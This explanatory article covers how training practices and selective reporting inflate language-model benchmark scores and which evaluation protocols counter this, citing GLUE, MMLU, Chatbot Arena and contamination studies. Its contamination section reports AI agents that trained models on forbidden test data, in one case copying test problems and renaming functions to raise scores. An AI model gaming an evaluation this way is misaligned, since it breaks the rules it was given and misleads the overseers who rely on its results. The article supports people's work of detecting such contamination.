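# How training tricks and selective reporting raise benchmark scores, and how evaluation protocols guard against them

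## What a benchmark score measures and how it can mislead

A benchmark is a standard test for machine-learning systems. It consists of a task, examples with known answers, a scoring rule and usually a public ranking. Researchers use benchmarks to decide whether a new method improves on an old one, and companies quote them when they release a model. But a higher score can overstate how much the method, or the model that users eventually get, has improved, because the score also depends heavily on how developers train the systems they enter, which ones they choose to enter, and what they report.

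*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the benchmark format to DARPA, the American military research agency. DARPA had spent years funding machine translation and vision research that made grand promises, but it had no good way to measure progress. In the late 1980s it began to set concrete problems, share data for building solutions, and grade every group on examples the group had not seen.

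### Training, validation and test data

Most language models learn in stages. Pre-training adjusts a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it can predict words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose, such as film reviews that people have marked positive or negative. Around 2018, developers usually entered a language benchmark by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on the benchmark's own training examples. Now they more often give a general-purpose model written instructions and grade its replies.

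A benchmark for fine-tuned models splits its examples into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and which of several runs to keep. They report the score on the test set, which should play no part in any earlier choice. Once someone has picked a version of the model because it did well on certain examples, its score on those examples is no longer a fair estimate of how it will do on others.

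*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which combines nine English-language tasks with between 634 and 393,000 training examples each. In one of the smaller tasks, Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), the model has to decide whether one piece of text implies another: "The firm opened a plant in Lyon" implies "The firm has operated in France", but not "The firm is French". Wang and colleagues pooled data from four rounds of an annual competition to get about 2,500 training examples, 277 validation examples and 3,000 test examples. The two answers are about equally common, so guessing earns roughly 50%.

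A developer enters by running a system on the test examples and uploading its answers to the GLUE website. The site grades them and publishes a score for each task, along with the plain average across tasks, which determines the system's leaderboard rank. RTE therefore counts as much in the ranking as a question-matching task with 391,000 test examples. The site accepts only two submissions a day from each user, to keep people from fitting their systems to the hidden answers. A researcher who wants to compare a dozen versions will naturally use the validation set instead, which has 277 examples for RTE. Wang and colleagues published their own validation scores as a reference for later work.

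Language models outgrew GLUE within a couple of years, and it is now a piece of history. The arithmetic has not aged.

### How far one score can be off

Those 277 pairs stand in for all the pairs that someone could have collected in the same way. The quantity of interest is a model's true accuracy, meaning the accuracy it would have on that whole population. The American standards institute NIST calls this "generalized accuracy" and distinguishes it from "benchmark accuracy", the share of correct answers on the fixed set. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* points out that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the population.

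Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which a score is a sound estimate of performance on the population: the test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Training on the test answers violates the first condition. Less obviously, choosing among several versions of a model by their test scores also violates it, because the answers then help determine which version gets reported.

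How many examples are enough is a matter of calculation. Suppose a model has true accuracy p and answers n independent questions. The number of correct answers will vary from one draw of questions to the next, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The typical size of the resulting error in the score, the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score, calculated with the observed accuracy in place of the unknown true accuracy p. For a model that scores 70% on RTE's validation set, p(1 − p) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Dividing by the set's 277 examples gives 0.00076, and the square root is 0.028, or about 2.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, from about 64.6% to 75.4%.

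On 277 examples, a new method at 72% and an old one at 70% differ by only five or six correct answers. If the two scores came from separate samples of that size, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.9 points, though comparing the methods question by question on the same examples can reduce it. A single score of 70% on the 3,000 test examples is more precise, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, because it shrinks with the square root of their number.

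However, the formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, the formula usually produces error bars that are much too small. In an extreme case, a model that answers 50 out of 50 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero. RTE's validation set is close to the size where this becomes a problem, but the formula still gives a rough estimate for a score of 70%, which is well below 100%. The formula can also understate the error when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller calculated a standard error about three times as large after accounting for the grouping.

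### Three claims behind one number

A score depends on luck in training as well as luck in the choice of questions. A recipe fixes everything that determines a training run (the data, architecture, optimiser and settings) except the random seed, a number the software uses to set the initial weights and the order of the examples. Running the recipe again with a new seed produces a different model with a different true accuracy.

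Changing the seed alone can drastically change a model's score. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large 59 times on 2,000 examples of a task that involved spotting false answers to questions, changing only the seed. Most runs scored about 97%, but roughly one in five fell below the researchers' standard, and several scored close to chance. The average fell between the two clusters, at a score that almost no individual run produced.

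A report of "70% on RTE" may accordingly stand for any of three claims.

A reported accuracy of 70% may be a claim that one particular set of trained weights has a true accuracy of about 70%. A single score on an untouched test set is enough to support that claim, within the standard error. This is the claim that matters to someone who will use those weights unchanged.

A reported score may be a claim about how well a training recipe does on average. If A(s) is the true accuracy of the model that seed s produces, the claim is about the mean of A(s) over all seeds, and only repeated runs can support it. Researchers who say that one method beats another are usually making this kind of claim too. A hospital that retrains a published recipe on its own records will get a new run, so it needs to know what accuracy to expect from such runs. It may also want to know how often they fail, which an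 average can hide. The standard error above doesn't measure variation between runs. Grading one run on a million questions would determine that run's accuracy almost exactly, but the next run's accuracy would still be unknown.

A benchmark score may instead be a claim about what a method can reach with a given tuning budget. For example, a developer might try 50 configurations, keep the one that does best on the validation set, and score it on the test set. Strictly speaking, each configuration is a separate recipe, so the claim covers a family of recipes that share a method. The claim means little unless the developer also reports the budget, since trying more configurations tends to turn up a better one.

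These claims can favor different methods. Imagine that method X averages 71% with its default settings and reaches 72% after 50 configurations are tried, while method Y averages 69% and reaches 75% under the same conditions. X is the better choice for someone who will run the defaults once, and Y is better for a team with enough computing time to tune it. A paper that compares a tuned Y with an untuned X would report a four-point gap, which is neither the difference between the methods at their defaults nor the difference after both are tuned.

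In *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, Raschka (2018) treats these three tasks as separate problems that call for separate techniques, and warns against relying on one fixed split when the dataset is small.

Readers often cannot tell whether a developer is making a claim about the released model or about the training recipe. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues examined the model cards (the descriptions published with models) of 300 fine-tuned language models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only three reported results from more than one training run. In their random sample of 200, more than half of the cards listed the seed, which was nearly always 42, the default in the most common training software. Two of the 300 cards disclosed that the released model was the best of three seeds, and gave only the best score. That score may describe the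 released weights well, but it is a poor forecast of what someone would get by rerunning the recipe.

### Real gains with the wrong credit, and selected noise

Some practices raise a model's true accuracy but can still lead people to the wrong conclusion. Further training on the benchmark's own data, training on several tasks, and combining several trained models in an ensemble can all improve accuracy on new questions of the same kind. The improvement misleads when researchers credit it to a new architecture that was trained on extra data the baseline did not receive, or when a company reports the score of a large ensemble but gives its users a single model.

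Reporting the highest of several scores can overstate a model's accuracy, because each score is the sum of a true accuracy and an error that is as likely to be upward as downward. The highest score tends to include a large upward error along with any real advantage. On new questions the error is drawn afresh and averages zero, so that part of the gain disappears. Picking the best random seed, searching over hyperparameters and testing many versions against one leaderboard all select noise to some degree. They can also find more accurate models, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is real.

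The GLUE baselines give some evidence of the effect. Wang and colleagues trained each baseline three times and used validation scores to choose which run to keep. Six baselines had a separate model for each task, and for each of these models they kept the run with the best validation score on its task. All six baselines scored lower on RTE's test set than on its validation set, by 2.3 to 6.6 points and by 4.9 on average. One dropped from 58.5% to 51.9%, barely above guessing. Another six baselines learned all the tasks together, and for these they kept the run with the best average validation score across nine tasks, of which RTE was only one. Their RTE scores dropped by only 1.5 points on average.

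Selection may not explain the whole drop. The baselines share the same 277 validation examples, which may have been easier than the test examples, and Wang and colleagues also used validation scores to decide when to stop training. If three equally good models made independent errors, the best score among them would be about 2.5 points too high on a set of this size, roughly half the drop in the single-task models. Still, the gap is larger where models were chosen by their validation score on RTE itself, as one would expect if selection contributed.

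Testing on new questions from the same population is the natural way to check whether a gain came from selecting a lucky result, but it doesn't show whether the gain was credited to the wrong cause. An ensemble that beats a single model by three points will probably beat it by about three points again. To find out whether the new architecture caused the gain, researchers have to give the baseline the same extra data or the same number of models and rerun the comparison.

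### Why researchers still rely on benchmarks

Many criticisms of benchmarks go beyond training tricks and selective reporting. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings, from biased datasets to tests that do not measure the ability they are named after. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks developers highlight serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation. A score could be an excellent estimate of accuracy on sentence pairs like those in RTE and still be weak evidence that a model understands language.

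The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes Hardt calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, starts by considering why the field advanced even though researchers put the test set on the internet and competed over it for years, when statistical theory calls for locking it away. Hardt's explanation is that model rankings replicate even though accuracies do not. Models that did well on ImageNet, the image-classification benchmark behind the advances of the 2010s, also did well elsewhere. When researchers built a deliberately different dataset from noisy web data and retrained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the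 models ranked in the same order.

Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a 2019 replication of ImageNet in which researchers collected a new, harder test set. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models barely changed. If years of competition had mainly selected for noise, the ranking should have been scrambled. Koyejo concludes that a benchmark can rank models well even when its scores are a poor measure of their absolute performance, but that the reliability of the ranking has to be shown for each benchmark.

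Benchmark rankings are less reliable for language models than they were for image classifiers. Koyejo notes that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. According to Hardt, adding weak models to a ranking that averages over many tasks can change the order at the top. Developers also train on vast collections of web text, so outsiders cannot know how much a model has trained on the task being tested, and a worse model may rank higher because it had more of that training. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing, so that all of them have the same preparation.

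## Further training on the benchmark's own data

A model's benchmark score depends partly on how much it has been trained on that kind of test. Around 2019, researchers described this training in their papers. Most of it is now part of the training of general-purpose models, where outsiders can't see it.

### Further pre-training on a task's text

In further pre-training, a developer continues a model's general training on text from the target dataset, whose test portion supplies the reported score. Suppose the task is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The developer takes the training reviews without their labels, hides some of the words, typically 15%, and trains the model to guess them from the surrounding text. The model goes through the reviews many times, with different words hidden each time. The developer then fine-tunes it on the labelled training reviews as usual,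 and uses the test reviews only at the end, to score it.

A model that has to fill in the missing word in "the acting was ___ but the script let everyone down" learns the vocabulary of film reviews and the way reviewers mix praise with complaint, even though it isn't told which reviews are positive. It then has less to learn from the labelled examples. The text of a benchmark is also often unrepresentative of its field, so general pre-training may have covered it poorly. For example, ChemProt, a test about chemicals and proteins, uses only abstracts of recent, high-impact articles from categories its makers picked by hand.

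In *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019), Sun, Qiu and colleagues took BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, and trained it for another 100,000 steps on film reviews from the IMDb dataset. Its error rate on the 25,000 test reviews fell from 5.40% to 4.37%, which is about 260 fewer mistakes. The standard error of each score is only about 0.14 percentage points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of test reviews.

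The results depended on the source of the text. When Sun and colleagues used Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops instead, the error on IMDb was about 5.2%. With text from Yahoo! Answers it was 5.52%, slightly worse than with no further pre-training. Further pre-training on the benchmark's own text failed on TREC, a set of about 5,500 short questions. BERT's error was 3.2% after training on TREC's own questions and 1.8% after training on the much larger Yahoo! collection, a difference of only seven answers on the 500-question test.

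Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, ran a broader study with RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. For each of eight classification tasks, they trained RoBERTa for 100 passes over the task's unlabelled training text, then fine-tuned it with five random seeds. The scores below are averages over the seeds, measured in F1, which runs from 0 to 100 here and penalises both false alarms and misses.

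| Task | Test examples | RoBERTa | With further pre-training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 3,469 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 0.7 |
| RCT (sentences in medical abstracts) | 30,135 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 0.5 |
| ACL-ARC (purposes of citations) | 139 | 63.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 |
| SciERC (relations in computer science papers) | 974 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 2.0 |
| HyperPartisan (partisan news) | 65 | 86.6 | 90.4 | 3.8 |
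| AGNews (news topics) | 7,600 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 0.6 |
| Helpfulness (product reviews) | 25,000 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 3.4 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 25,000 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 0.5 |

The average gain is about two points, but the large gains are the least certain. On ACL-ARC, RoBERTa's score had a standard deviation of 5.8 points between seeds, and the 4.4-point gain is less than twice its standard error. The half-point gain on IMDb is about five times its standard error, because scores there hardly varied between seeds.

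Gururangan and colleagues tested whether any extra training would produce the same gain by training RoBERTa on a large body of text from an unrelated field. This lowered the score on five of the eight tasks. On the partisan news task, for example, the score dropped from 86.6 to 76.4 after training on computer science papers. Text from a neighbouring task could also lower the score. RoBERTa scored 81.9 on ChemProt with no further pre-training, but 80.4 after training on RCT's medical abstracts. The benefit of training on a benchmark's own data therefore carries over to new questions from the same source, but it may not extend to another dataset in the same field.

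A new architecture that has had this further training could therefore score two points higher than plain RoBERTa even if the architecture adds nothing. Giving the baseline the same training takes little compute. On a version of RCT with 500 documents, training on the task's text was nearly 60 times faster than training on the whole biomedical collection.

### Practising the test task

Developers of general-purpose models rarely train openly on a single benchmark's text, but they do mix material that resembles benchmarks into late pre-training or into the instruction data (the examples of requests and good replies that teach a model to be an assistant). *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. Some developers add question-and-answer examples to the pre-training data, as Qwen 1.5's did, or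 rewrite ordinary documents as questions and answers. Others, including the developers of Llama 3 and Gemma, choose their data mixture by checking which one does best on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard any of this as cheating, and compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

To measure the effect, they evaluated 56 base models, meaning models that have had pre-training but no tuning as assistants. They used two benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They split the models at November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention these practices, and fitted the equation

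A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is a model's accuracy and C is the computation spent on pre-training it. The constant r is the accuracy of guessing, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same amount of computation.

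That advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. The advantage shrank to a statistically insignificant half a point on each benchmark.

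Equal scores after fine-tuning don't show by themselves whether the newer models had previously only practised the benchmark's format or had learned something more useful. Heavy fine-tuning may have taught the older models what the newer ones already knew. It didn't remove every difference between models, since accuracy afterwards still rose steadily with pre-training computation.

Another experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gives better evidence for MMLU, because it changes the question format and leaves the models alone. It also uses ARC, which tests science knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. These two benchmarks are usually scored without showing the model a list of options. The software checks which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had almost no advantage over older ones when scored this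 way. When the team presented the same questions with lettered options, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. When they scored MMLU without listed options, the lead there fell to less than one point. Newer models were mostly better at handling multiple-choice questions, since memorised answers would not explain why their lead depended on the format.

The evidence for GSM8K is less direct. The researchers fine-tuned some of the older models on mathematics examples and compared them with copies that had not been fine-tuned. The gap was 22 points, close to the 19-point gap between the new and old models, so fine-tuning can evidently produce a gap of that size. But fine-tuning may also teach a model some mathematics, which makes familiarity and ability harder to separate here.

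These models date from before 2025, so the exact figures are dated. Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia families before the equal fine-tuning, but no family stood out after it. Across all the models, the apparent progress since November 2023 in accuracy per unit of computation shrank about sixfold. This measure leaves out the savings from running smaller models. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion after similar pre-training computation, and it is much cheaper to run.

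### Training for one leaderboard or one test

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, read two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. Nobody can publish the test questions in advance, because visitors keep writing new ones. But companies collect the requests that their models receive there, including those sent to private test versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, and tested how much training on such data helps a model.

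A 7-billion-parameter base model was fine-tuned three times with the same settings. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data, and other instruction data made up the rest. Each model was then tested on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from the Arena. GPT-4o judged each reply against one from Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The corresponding MMLU scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

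The rise on ArenaHard is too large to result from the choice of its 500 requests. Singh and colleagues also did no tuning, so a company that tuned its model might gain more. However, they trained only one model per data mixture and used an AI judge instead of human voters. Some of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. Flat scores on MMLU are also weak evidence that the Arena data did no good elsewhere, because chat conversations are unlikely to teach the facts that MMLU tests. Chat requests from another source would have been a better check. Part of the gain may also come from near-repeats, since 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

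Training a model for a single benchmark and nothing else is an even narrower form of preparation. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do this without human help, using four base models and seven benchmarks. An agent received a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 data-centre chip. It had to find or make training data, write the training code and hand in a trained model. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models without further training scored 7.5%, and the official versions that their developers had tuned as assistants scored 51.1%.

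The agents sometimes outscored developers' own assistant versions on a single target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a task from the benchmark BFCL, which asks the model to write a correctly formed call to software. Google's own assistant version scored 67%. Google had far more computation and expertise, but it was building a model for many uses. Rank and colleagues scored each trained model only on its target, so the results don't show how much it lost on other tasks.

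Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for three of the four base models. With Qwen3-4B, the best general-purpose agent scored 36.5% overall, below the official version's 44.8%, but it scored higher on function calling, at 93.5% against 84.0%. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raise PostTrainBench scores further by organising the agent's work, for instance with a structured search for training data.

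Some of such a gain can come from learning the answer format rather than from new knowledge. The base models averaged 8.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, where guessing would earn 25%. They often failed to give an answer in the form the scoring software expected. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt and dropping the chat format raised their weighted average over all seven benchmarks from 7.5% to 18.1%, without any training. Rank and colleagues expect that agents can reach around 30% mainly by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Such training makes the models more useful in deployment but adds little to their knowledge.

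### Practice and memorised answers

Researchers use the term contamination when a model has already seen the test questions, which is different from having practised the task. A student who works through old examination papers will probably do better on a new one, but one who has memorised this year's answers will do well only if the questions stay the same.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately pre-trained models on test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, and their training data combined ordinary text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems. With up to ten copies, accuracy stayed close to that of models trained without the test problems. At around 100 copies, it jumped towards the maximum. When the researchers changed either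 the wording or the numbers in the problems, accuracy fell back to the level of the uncontaminated models, which was practically zero.

These models were too small to do competition mathematics, so they had to rely mostly on memory. A large model that had seen the same problems might solve many of the altered versions without relying on memory, so its score would drop less. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (Hasan, Babar and colleagues, 2025) shows that memory alone can give a weak model high scores on a public leaderboard. The researchers trained a 69-million-parameter model on the test answers to nine of the ten tasks in HELM-lite, a widely used benchmark collection. It beat the best listed model on all nine tasks but scored zero on the held-out task.

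Agents trying to raise a model's score may contaminate it without being told to. Rank and colleagues forbade training on test data and used another AI model to check each run's code. The checker flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. One agent loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times. Another copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which produced the 89% result in function calling, trained three of the four base models on that benchmark's test data, apparently because the website labelled the data "train". A flagged run receives the base model's score, so the 89% presumably came from a clean run, but the researchers say their checker may miss cases.

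The usual guard is to search the training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough version, which checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. A search like this can rule out copies, but it doesn't measure how much a model has been trained on the task, and outsiders can't run it when the training data is secret.

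Evaluators can use new questions to check for contamination without access to the training data. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, propose generating a new test automatically from recent scientific preprints every six months. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill a gap or choose the passage that comes next. They treat the difference between a model's results on public tests and on the new ones as a sign of contamination. But sorting sentences is a different task from answering medical questions, for example, so a model could do worse on the new test without having seen any old answers. Versions of the original questions with different wording or numbers allow a cleaner comparison because the task stays the same.

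A developer who controls the training data can also try to correct the score. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, suggest inserting some test questions into the training data on purpose, at known rates. The developer can then learn how the model behaves on questions it has certainly seen, and estimate for every other question the probability m that the model saw it. A second estimate, q, is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without seeing it. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the question contributes

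m · q + (1 − m) · y

to the corrected score. A correct answer with m = 0.8 and q = 0.5 counts as 0.6 instead of 1. In simulations, about ten inserted examples were enough to calibrate the first estimate. It worked almost perfectly for questions that the model had seen 64 times or more, and barely better than chance for those it had seen once. Estimating q took much more data.

### Giving every model the same preparation

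None of these checks deals with differences in how much models have trained on material like the test, which break no rule and leave no copied question to find. Hardt proposed giving every model the same further training on the benchmark's own data before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) later applied this proposal to 61 models from six families, each with at most 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks, including RTE.

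For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on up to 50,000 of its training examples for five passes. They did this at three learning rates, kept the version with the best validation score and graded it on the test set. If a benchmark had no validation set, they set aside a fifth of the training examples for validation. To save computation, they adjusted only a small number of weights. Fine-tuning 61 models on 24 benchmarks produced 1,464 tuned models and a ranking of the models on each benchmark. They also ranked the same models without any fine-tuning, which they call direct evaluation.

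To see whether two benchmarks agree about which models are better, they used Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of models and asks whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. If one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, the rankings agree on two pairs of models and disagree on one, so τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

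Tau averaged 0.52 across all 276 pairs of benchmarks under direct evaluation and 0.76 after the equal fine-tuning. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs. A tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank about 24% of these pairs, or roughly 440, in opposite order, and a tau of 0.76 means that they do so for about 12%, or 220. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Tau between the two mathematics tests, which one would expect to agree even before the fine-tuning, rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

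To check whether fine-tuning itself had created this agreement, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, too recent to have been in its training data. For base models, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed closely with the benchmark rankings afterward, with an average tau of 0.78. This suggests that fine-tuning brought out differences that already existed.

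Still, rankings can agree without being accurate, and the test was fairly easy. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and any sensible method will rank the largest above the smallest. That range can't explain why agreement rose, since the same models were used both times, but it does make a tau of 0.76 weak evidence that the method can rank two leading models of similar size. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks where fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the method may look better on the remaining 24 than it would on an arbitrary benchmark.

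Train-before-test measures how good a model can become at a task after some preparation, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. Potential matters to a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records. Direct evaluation is more useful to someone who will use a released assistant without further training, because any practice the developer has already given the model is part of what the user gets. Models can't be included in a train-before-test comparison if their developers don't allow fine-tuning.

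Fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's training set may reduce the advantage that contaminated models have, but it isn't guaranteed to remove it. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned models on MATH's training problems, clean models got better at predicting the test solutions, but heavily contaminated ones got worse, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorised.

### When there is no suitable training set

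Many newer benchmarks come without training examples. AIME, a set of American competition problems that developers often quote, has only 30 questions a year. The evaluator then has to choose other training data, and the choice can affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked reasoning. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by over 16 percentage points between collections, which could easily reverse the order of two models.

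One proposal is to replace the training set with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training adjusts its weights to favour those that earn a reward. In the first stage, the model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the kind of reply the test requires. In the second stage, it answers each test question many times without access to the correct answers. The software treats the most common answer to each question as correct and rewards the model for giving it. Using a different question in the first stage changed the result by less than one point.

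Training on the test questions, even without their answers, could raise scores on those questions alone. To check this, Wang and Heckel split the MATH problems in half, trained models on one half and tested them on both. The models scored almost equally well on the two halves, so the gain carried over to questions they had not trained on.

Wang and Heckel used the method to re-examine claims about reasoning. Several groups had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B further and reported improvements in mathematics of 27 points on average over the base model. Most of that gap disappeared after they gave the base model and the models trained from it the same preparation. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the written solutions of a much stronger model and kept its lead.

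Their conclusion that many of the reported gains came from familiarity with the task may be too strong. The 27-point figure uses scores from the original papers, while they measured the later scores themselves, so differences in testing may account for some of the change. Their preparation is also close to the training that produced several of the improved models. If it teaches the base model to reason better, the gap would close even if the original gains were real. The experiment does show that someone willing to do this extra training could start from the base model and lose little, although the choice of starting model still mattered in some cases, most clearly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill.

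## Training on several tasks at once or in sequence

Training a model on labelled examples from other tasks can also raise its benchmark score. In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) raised BERT's accuracy on RTE's test set from 70.1% to 80.1% by training it on a much larger set of similar sentence pairs before fine-tuning it on RTE. The gain held on 3,000 test pairs that were not in the training data. But if they had also changed the architecture, they could easily have credited all ten points to that change.

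### Sequential and joint training

Phang and colleagues first trained the larger, 24-layer version of BERT for up to three passes over MNLI, a set of 393,000 sentence pairs. The model had to classify each pair by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. They then attached a new output layer, the part of the network that turns its representation of the text into an answer, and fine-tuned the model on RTE's 2,500 pairs. RTE is almost the same task as MNLI but has only two possible answers.

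Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, trained a model called MT-DNN on all nine GLUE tasks together. The tasks share one set of layers, initially copied from BERT, and each task has its own output layer. The training program divides every dataset into small batches and shuffles the batches together. Each batch comes from a single task and adjusts the shared layers and that task's output layer. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the model for each task.

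Joint training tries to minimise a weighted sum of the tasks' losses:

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + wₘLₘ(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, Lᵢ is the average loss on task i (a measure of how wrong the model's answers are), and wᵢ is the importance of that task. Training usually works on one task at a time. Picking task i with probability pᵢ has the same effect, on average, as setting wᵢ to pᵢ. MT-DNN's shuffling picks tasks in proportion to their size, so about 41% of the batches come from MNLI and about 0.3% from RTE.

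The sampling rule can greatly affect scores. In *Task Selection Policies for Multitask Learning*, Glover and Hokamp (2019) trained the smaller version of BERT on eight GLUE tasks with several rules, using three random seeds for each. The average validation score was 74.9 with sampling by dataset size and 79.1 when every task was equally likely. Most of the difference came from a few tasks, especially CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. CoLA's score, a correlation that runs from 0 for guessing to 100, was 18.5 with sampling by size and 48.2 with equal sampling. RTE scores were slightly higher with sampling by size, even though RTE has the smallest dataset of the eight, presumably because the model learned most of what RTE requires from MNLI. The best rule, which averaged 80.5, was one that Glover and Hokamp derived from the record of an earlier run, favouring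 tasks on which the model was still doing badly but improving.

There is little evidence on whether joint or sequential training works better. Phang and colleagues compared them on GPT, an early OpenAI model. Its validation accuracy on RTE was 54.2% after fine-tuning on RTE alone, 70.4% after MNLI followed by RTE, and 68.6% after training on both together. The last two results differ by only five of the 277 validation examples.

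### Which tasks gain and which lose

Tasks with few training examples tend to gain the most from training on other tasks as well. Phang and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI, another large set of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI, and then fine-tuned it on MNLI, varying only the amount of MNLI data. With 1,000 MNLI examples, the SNLI stage raised validation accuracy from 69.7% to 78.6%. With 5,000, it raised accuracy from 77.1% to 80.6%. With all 393,000, it made almost no difference (86.2% without SNLI and 86.1% with it).

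The intermediate task also has to suit the target task. BERT scored 70.0% on RTE's validation set without an intermediate task and 83.4% after training on MNLI. Training first on QQP, which asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, raised the score only to 74.7%, and training first to spot sentences with swapped words lowered it to 59.6%. All four intermediate tasks the researchers tried lowered the score on CoLA. A model can usually tell whether one sentence implies another without detecting small grammatical errors, so training on MNLI may teach it to ignore what CoLA tests.

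In joint training, tasks can also produce conflicting updates to the shared weights. Glover and Hokamp submitted their best multi-task model to GLUE and compared it with published results for copies of BERT fine-tuned on one task each. The scores below are accuracies, except on CoLA and STS-B, where they are correlations.

| Task | Training examples | Single-task | Multi-task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
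| RTE (entailment) | 2,500 | 66.4 | 74.5 | +8.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrases in news) | 3,700 | 84.8 | 83.7 | −1.1 |
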